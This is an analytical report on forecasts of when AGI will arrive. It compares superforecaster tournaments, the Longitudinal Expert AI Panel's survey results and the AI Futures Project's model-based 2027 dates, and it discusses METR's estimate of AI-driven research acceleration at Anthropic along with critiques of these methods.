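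The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the median lower and upper ends of their 90% ranges were 2035 and 2120. To qualify, a single AI system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions competently across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A straight line through the Bostrom forecasts reaches 50% in about 2077, so the superforecasters seem to have expected an AI to pass all four tests about 17 years before Bostrom would call any system AGI. Those who gave late dates mainly doubted whether making existing systems larger would be enough.

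After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters filled in a survey, without incentives or teamwork. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, compared with about 42% on the line through the Bostrom forecasts, though the survey used a stricter definition, taken from the Future Fund and including its clause on equally profound transformations. Hadshar also notes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent. About 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, while 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. A single coherent forecaster could not give the later deadline a lower probability, since it includes the earlier one.

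Good Judgment's panel gave 40% for the same year a few months later, under nearly the same definition, so a strict definition can't be the whole reason for the 13%. Good Judgment's original 21 forecasters included more people with expertise in AI, and they had studied a long report on the subject. The panel also had months to discuss the questions and made its last forecasts after GPT-4 appeared. Any of these differences could have raised its estimate, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

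## What does the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel show about superforecasters and experts?

Superforecasters and AI experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made nearly the same forecast for AGI. In April and May 2026, the median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the experts' median to the late 2050s.

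The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was a single exercise. About once a month, LEAP asks superforecasters, experts and the public the same questions, so it can show where the groups differ and whether the differences last.

### Who is on the panel

The institute began the surveys in June 2025 and plans to run them for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three waves. Across those waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. More than half of the people counted as experts are economists or policy specialists.

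The institute wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It looked for computer scientists who were among the most cited in AI or had written top-rated conference papers, and for economists who publish on AI or belong to a standing panel of prominent US economists. Industry members had contributed to leading models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and policy members came from organisations such as Brookings and RAND. Invitees could also recommend others. The panel includes ten of the 200 most cited authors in AI.

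The institute's lists eventually included about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 (7%) completed a survey. The other 59 experts on the panel presumably came mostly through recommendations. By contrast, 60 of the 67 Good Judgment superforecasters the institute invited took part. The public sample of 1,400 consists largely of people who had put unusual effort into the institute's earlier studies.

Few of the invited experts accepted, and those who did might see AI differently from those who didn't. About 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone working on AI safety, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The institute corrects for this by giving less weight to over-represented groups and more to under-represented ones, which barely changes the main results. This is reassuring,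 but weighting can correct only for traits the institute recorded, so it would not help if the lab employees who expected the fastest progress were also the least likely to answer surveys.

Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Superforecasters nonetheless spend the longest on each survey, a median of 90 minutes, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, which it calculates with scoring rules such as the Brier score. For some questions that outside data can't settle, it scores forecasts against the panel's later responses.

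Panellists also explain each forecast in writing. In the first three waves they wrote 1.7 million words, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Human judges and language models score these rationales, and the best ones win prizes. The institute keeps its criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. Researchers use the rationales to learn what separates high forecasts from low ones. In Wave 9, for example, panellists forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), those who gave early dates pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough to prompt such a restriction. Those who gave late dates argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology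 rather than its release.

### How closely the two groups agree

When the panel launched, Murphy and colleagues reported that superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and that where they differed, experts usually expected more progress. The four kinds of expert did not differ systematically from each other. Computer scientists and economists made similar forecasts, though they might have been expected to disagree about how fast AI would spread.

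Although the medians were similar, individual experts disagreed widely. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Across the questions on which experts gave a range, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

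The launch pattern had weakened by spring 2026. These are results from Waves 8 and 9:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that by 2040 AI matters at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture | 35% | 31.5% | – |
| Chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
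| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share who expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Superforecasters still expected slightly less impact by 2040 than experts did, although their forecasts on that question had risen about twice as much as the experts' since the first wave. They were more likely than experts to expect a serious AI accident or attack, but also more likely to think AI would do good overall. These views are compatible because $100 billion of damage is small compared with what a widely useful technology could add to the economy over decades.

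The agreement between superforecasters and experts should not count as two independent confirmations of the same forecast, because both groups receive the same background information and historical figures with each question. They can also compare their answers with everyone else's once the institute publishes a wave's results, which may explain some of the agreement.

### The 2030 scenarios

The meaning of one launch result that seemed to bear directly on AGI was less clear than the institute first suggested. The first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a useful assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. Under rapid progress, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any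 human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. A moderate scenario lies between them.

Panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute reported these figures as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

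In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. In an election, for example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 80% or 90% sure that the candidate will win.

The blogger titotal worked out how far an expert's forecast of the panel's vote could differ from the expert's own probability. Suppose an expert on a 57-member panel thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert expects 49 members to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 to do so if it isn't, because people will judge the same events differently. The institute scores answers to this question by their squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average of 49 and 13, weighted by how likely each outcome is. That is more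 than a third of the panel, compared with the expert's probability of 23%.

The two numbers are equal only if the expert expects the whole panel to agree and be right. The vote for "rapid" would then be either 100% or 0%, and the weighted average would equal the probability. Expecting disagreement tends to pull low answers up and high answers down. So if experts answered the question as written, 23% probably overstates how likely they thought rapid progress was.

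Some panellists probably answered a different question from the one they were asked. The scenarios were three and a half pages long and didn't end with a reminder of what to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, acknowledged that he had misread the question. Since nobody knows how many others did the same, nobody can calculate the experts' true probabilities from their answers.

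The institute accepted the criticism. By early December 2025 it had changed both the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. It still defended asking about votes, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that each of the paper's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one question has little effect on them. titotal agreed that the mistake did not undermine the rest of the paper, and suggested asking for both a probability and a prediction of the vote. This would give the institute something to score and show readers what the experts believe.

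Bouchard also thought that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. None of the scenarios described AI standing still, so panellists who expected that had to choose the slow scenario, which included robots that load dishwashers, as their best match. The choice of scenarios might also have led others to expect more progress. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some panellists believed the slow scenario had already come true. Neither side had results from a second version of the question, so the size of any effect is unknown.

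### The AGI question in Wave 8

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI by name. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
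- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same summary gives a different definition, under which a commercial system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but a system could meet this definition while failing in a few whole occupations, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. The two criteria in the main text are more specific, and the footnote looks like a loose paraphrase of them.

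LEAP's version of AGI is probably easier to build than the one Good Judgment's superforecasters considered in 2023, which had to do any human's job for $25 an hour or less. It needs no robots and can cost much more than a human worker. It is harder in one respect, because it must outperform nearly all professionals rather than just do their jobs. It must also be on sale, so a model that a company kept for its own use would not count.

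Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. The 2030 question also depends on a vote, but it asked how large the vote would be, so its answers are not probabilities.

The forecast is still about the panel's opinion. The panel could recognise AGI years after it arrived, especially since the definition covers every non-physical occupation and a sceptic could object by naming a single exception. It could also recognise AGI too early. The institute has promised only three years of surveys, so forecasters who name a year such as 2047 have to predict the opinion of a panel that may no longer exist. Most of them probably just forecast when AGI would arrive.

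### From conditional to unconditional dates

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert put a 25% chance on this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 0.8 removes the assumption:

| Year | Probability if a majority agrees before 2100 | Calculation | Unconditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
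| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 0.8 × 1.00 | 80% |

The typical expert therefore thinks AGI is less likely than not to have arrived by 2050. A straight line from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065 reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058. The institute's heading for this result omits the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Quoting 2050 as the experts' median date puts AGI seven or eight years earlier than their answers imply.

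For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047. Their unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The institute's summary includes no quartiles for this group. For the experts, the 62.5% point comes seven or eight years after the conditional median. If the superforecasters' answers are spread out similarly, their unconditional median is about 2055.

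These figures are approximate, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median date. In this invented panel of three, the median probability of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and the median chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, is 50%:

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 100% | 20% | 20% |
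| David | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Emma | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the last column is 25%. The error disappears if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, since the same person is then in the middle on both questions. That pattern seems more natural, because someone who sees few obstacles to AGI has reason to expect both that it will come and that it will be early. The conversion is therefore probably close, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

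The 20% that remains after 2100 covers the possibilities that AGI comes only in the next century, that it never comes, that a catastrophe prevents it, or that it exists but most of the panel doesn't accept that it does.

The converted figures are another reason to doubt that 23% was the experts' probability of rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its rapid scenario as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. That is more demanding than Wave 8's definition of AGI, yet the experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. They are very unlikely to have given a harder target a higher probability by an earlier date. The phrase "best matching" may partly explain the 23%, since a world could fall well short of the rapid scenario and still resemble it more than the moderate one. Expected disagreement among the voters would also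 have raised the figure.

LEAP's superforecasters reach a 40% probability in 2047, 23 years earlier than Good Judgment's 2023 panel did. LEAP's forecast follows three more years of AI progress, but its question also excludes physical work and sets a looser limit on cost. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each difference contributed to the gap.

### When will AI complete eight-hour tasks?

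In Wave 8, panellists also forecast when AI would reach a much nearer milestone, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The evaluation organisation METR measures this ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

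Superforecasters gave the earlier date here as well as for AGI. The difference of two or three years is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' quartiles for AGI. With only about 60 superforecasters, it could easily be due to chance. But it is evidence against the idea that superforecasters are always more cautious about AI than experts.

Both groups also predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase over the earlier record was most of what superforecasters and experts had expected over more than eight months.

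The short-term and long-term forecasts imply different rates of progress. To go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, the time horizon has to double about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings. The experts' date of 2030 allows three to four years for that, or roughly two and a half to three years per doubling, while the superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months. Either both groups expected progress to slow after 2026, drastically in the experts' case, or they answered each question without checking it against the other. If the seven-month pace continued from the Mythos result, AI would reach eight hours by early 2027.

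Even so, both groups expected AGI to arrive much later than AI that can do eight-hour software tasks. The gap between the median dates for the two milestones is 19 years for superforecasters and 20 for experts, and it would be longer with unconditional dates for AGI. A forecaster can consistently expect AI to do a programmer's day of work by 2028 and AGI to take decades, because AGI would have to outperform professionals in many occupations besides software, and METR's benchmark consists of tasks whose results are relatively easy to check.

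### Later waves

The next two waves had no question about when AGI would arrive. Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered AI's risks, and Wave 10, in June and July, covered its benefits. The Wave 8 dates therefore predate the advances of autumn 2026, and a new survey might well produce earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had.

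In Wave 10, panellists forecast economic growth assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 in that scenario, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert gave growth of 10% or more only a one-in-ten chance. Most of these experts would still not expect explosive growth 20 years after such AI arrives, so their dates for AGI should not be read as dates for transformative AI.

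## How does the AI Futures Project reach dates as early as 2027?

The AI Futures Project reaches its early dates by forecasting when AI will take over AI research and assuming that progress will then speed up. In November 2026, everyone who wrote its latest update expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would also match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Six months earlier, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel had put AGI in 2047, assuming it arrives this century.

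The project is a small team whose regular forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Lifland also co-founded Samotsvety, but these forecasts are not Samotsvety's.

### A model instead of a poll

The AI Futures Project starts with a mathematical model of AI progress. Each forecaster chooses a range of values for each of the model's inputs, such as how fast computing power will grow, and a computer runs the model many times with values from those ranges. This produces a probability for every possible date, and the forecaster then adjusts these probabilities for anything the model seems to leave out. The project publishes each person's forecast separately. LEAP, Samotsvety and Good Judgment instead ask each forecaster for a probability or a date and combine the answers.

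The AI Futures Project introduced its current model in *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). The team justified using a model by arguing that experts disagree widely about AGI and mostly haven't thought hard about when it will arrive. A model also lets readers see which assumptions produce a date, and change them. The team conceded that data supports only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasts therefore still depend on judgment, but readers can examine each judgment separately. However, one mistake in a shared model shifts everyone's dates in the same direction, whereas the errors of people who work separately partly cancel out.

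The forecasts concern four main milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the leading human experts at almost every cognitive task |
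| Artificial superintelligence | AI leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

When the team plots its forecasts of "AGI", it means TED-AI. Its dates for the first two milestones are not dates for AGI.

### When will AI automate coding?

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm lets a company reach the same ability with a third of the computing power, its effective compute triples without any new chips. The model projects the leading company's computing power, staff and software efficiency to estimate when its effective compute will reach a given level. The forecasters have to decide separately what level is enough for an Automated Coder, and they have three ways of doing this.

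The project's original method extrapolates METR's time horizon, the measure of task length that LEAP's panellists also forecast. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median guess was that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one year of human work at 80% success. The record in early May was about 3.1 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the time horizon has to double 9.3 times. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, that would take until June 2029.

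Kokotajlo's own April date was about a year earlier, partly because he expects each doubling to take less time than the last. He reasons that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which it could never become by doubling at a constant rate. When Kokotajlo tried a constant rate in December 2025, his date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

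By August the team saw "huge weaknesses" in this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) noted that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. The team preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so they assumed the excess over 1 grows exponentially.

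The simplest version needs three numbers. These are Kokotajlo's median estimates:

- **Uplift in August 2026: 2x.** A METR study had found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported about 4x in a survey. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.
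- **Doubling time of the excess: five months.** In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, a doubling about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, lengthens this to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.
- **Uplift needed for an Automated Coder: 20x.**

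The excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |

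The full model uses a required uplift of 32x, but this moves the date by only four months. The guess about the threshold therefore matters less than it does for time horizons. How much AI already helps matters more, and the evidence for that ranges from almost no help to a fourfold speed-up.

The third method extrapolates revenue. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have, then find the corresponding level of ability. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

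Each forecaster weights and combines the three methods. For Kokotajlo, all three gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He says he chose the inputs before working out the results. Still, the inputs all reflect one person's view of how fast AI is moving, so agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

### From coding to research

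The next part of the model concerns research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. A company with an Automated Coder can set up experiments much faster, but it has limited computing power to run them. Beyond some point, faster coding adds little, and progress depends on choosing better experiments. To estimate how quickly AI's research taste will improve, the team used how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. The model counts an AI as a Superhuman AI Researcher when its taste matches that of the top human researcher.

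Better AI then does better research, which produces still better AI. This feedback makes progress explode only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In December 2025, with Lifland's median inputs, taste did not improve fast enough. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take about seven and the third almost nine.

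In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings got shorter. If each took 30% less time than the last, infinitely many would fit into 20 months, but in the model progress levels off as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. These figures cover only taste. The full model also includes growing computing power, which makes progress faster.

### How the dates have moved

The project became widely known in April 2025 for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Even then, the team's median dates were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration that follows when AI does AI research, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo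 still thought it was the single most likely year.

The most likely year for AGI can easily come before the median, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take many decades, and those late possibilities make the median later. Some news coverage missed this distinction when the team's dates moved later during 2025. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the team as "backpedaling". According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the team responded that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with its new medians.

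The team's model had changed a great deal, though. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the "AI 2027" version. The AI Futures Project traced a five-year shift to these causes:

- About two years came from a smaller speed-up before AI fully automates coding. The old model had ignored the fact that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI was already helping.
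- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from new estimates of other inputs, mainly those for time horizons.

The team was therefore mostly correcting its model, and new evidence about AI played a smaller part. Lifland's own median moved less than the model's. In April 2025 the model had put a "superhuman coder", a somewhat harder milestone than an Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland had said 2030, to allow for unnoticed flaws in the model. In December 2025 he made the same kind of adjustment, forecasting an Automated Coder in mid-2032 when the new model gave late 2030. Kokotajlo's intuition still favoured earlier dates, but he mostly went with the model.

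Within months the dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he also reduced the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his Automated Coder date about six months earlier. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

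| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
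| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The team described the August changes as slight. All three forecasters gave at least a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027, but the date by which they were 90% sure it would arrive ranged from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to October 2070 for Lifland.

In August, the team also changed what its dates mean. It had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for regulation or other deliberate delays, and some members had been assuming there would be none. It decided that all its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts are therefore conditional, and members who think a deliberate slowdown is at all likely would give later unconditional dates.

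The November forecast was a much larger change than it appears in the table. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do everything an Automated Coder can, so anyone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 must also expect an Automated Coder by then. Lifland's date for an Automated Coder therefore moved at least two years earlier in three months. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

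### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The main reason for this change was METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

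Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 until then. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

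Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration would be measurement error.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it.

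In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated METR's findings into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI alone. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure, 1.72x. If the true acceleration was only 1.4x, the same calculation gives 1.3x.

A speed-up of 1.7x in overall progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. The argument has three steps:

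1. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If training compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
2. Software progress needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and experiment compute stays on trend, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times.
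3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more work. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but both numbers are very uncertain.

### How the estimate led to 2027

The team's model had not anticipated such a large speed-up. In August, even the version with Kokotajlo's inputs gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. On this measure reality was five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had put overall progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. The team then forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

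| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
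| Keep only the full model's simulations that show a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method discards every simulation that disagrees with METR's finding and bases the forecast on the rest. This is a sound way to learn from evidence if the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. But the remaining simulations were unusual to begin with, so METR's finding may mean that the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the growth in most simulations that reach 1.7x.

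Nearly all the results fall within 2027, but the methods are far from independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic or reports by its staff, and the team chose some of the methods after seeing METR's findings. If Anthropic's figures overstate the speed-up, most of these dates are too early. But most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

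### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but reconsidered after the AI Futures Project used them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more computing power. The distinction affects forecasts because money and the supply of chips limit how fast computing power can grow, whereas AI's contribution could compound as AI improves.

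Tadepalli estimates the size of this effect with a model by Greenblatt, which gives a 1.24x speed-up if experiment compute grows at twice its trend level while AI's help stays the same. That would explain about a quarter of the increase METR measured, only slightly more than the fifth that METR leaves for all causes other than AI. Tadepalli nonetheless expects experiment compute to have been roughly as important as AI. For that to be true, either experiment compute grew much more, or AI helped much less than METR thinks.

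Tadepalli argues for the latter. The 12x figure comes from informal polls that Anthropic's staff answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Even a 7x speed-up would be extraordinary. Adding people to a team speeds it up much less than making each member faster, so on Tadepalli's assumptions Anthropic would need about 50 times as many researchers to match a 7x speed-up. This implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI.

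When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison understates AI's total effect because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher, but not by much.

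If the two effects multiply, 1.24x from experiment compute and about 1.11x from AI give 1.38x. That is far below METR's main estimate of 1.9x, but almost exactly the 1.4x METR found when it included other companies' models. Tadepalli's explanation is therefore much more convincing if Anthropic's index exaggerates the acceleration.

Google DeepMind's recent models also support Tadepalli's view. They have largely caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, even though DeepMind's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic's. If AI assistance were decisive, the company with the most of it should be increasing its lead. Tadepalli acknowledges that Anthropic and OpenAI may still have a larger lead in unreleased models.

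METR studied the automation of AI research, but AI that excels at it may still lack abilities that other work requires. This is the most important objection for AGI, and it applies even if METR is right about everything. People who expect AGI to take decades often argue that progress elsewhere depends on data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but has not studied it enough to take a firm position.

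Tadepalli summarizes the team's forecast as superintelligence in 2027, which overstates it. The team's 35–65% is for TED-AI, an earlier milestone. In December 2025, the team acknowledged that its model converts ability in AI research into general ability only very roughly, yet its forecasts leave little time between a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI. Someone who thinks that step will take many years could accept the team's 2027 date for automated AI research and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

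## How do the teams' dates compare with Metaculus, AI researchers and AI companies?

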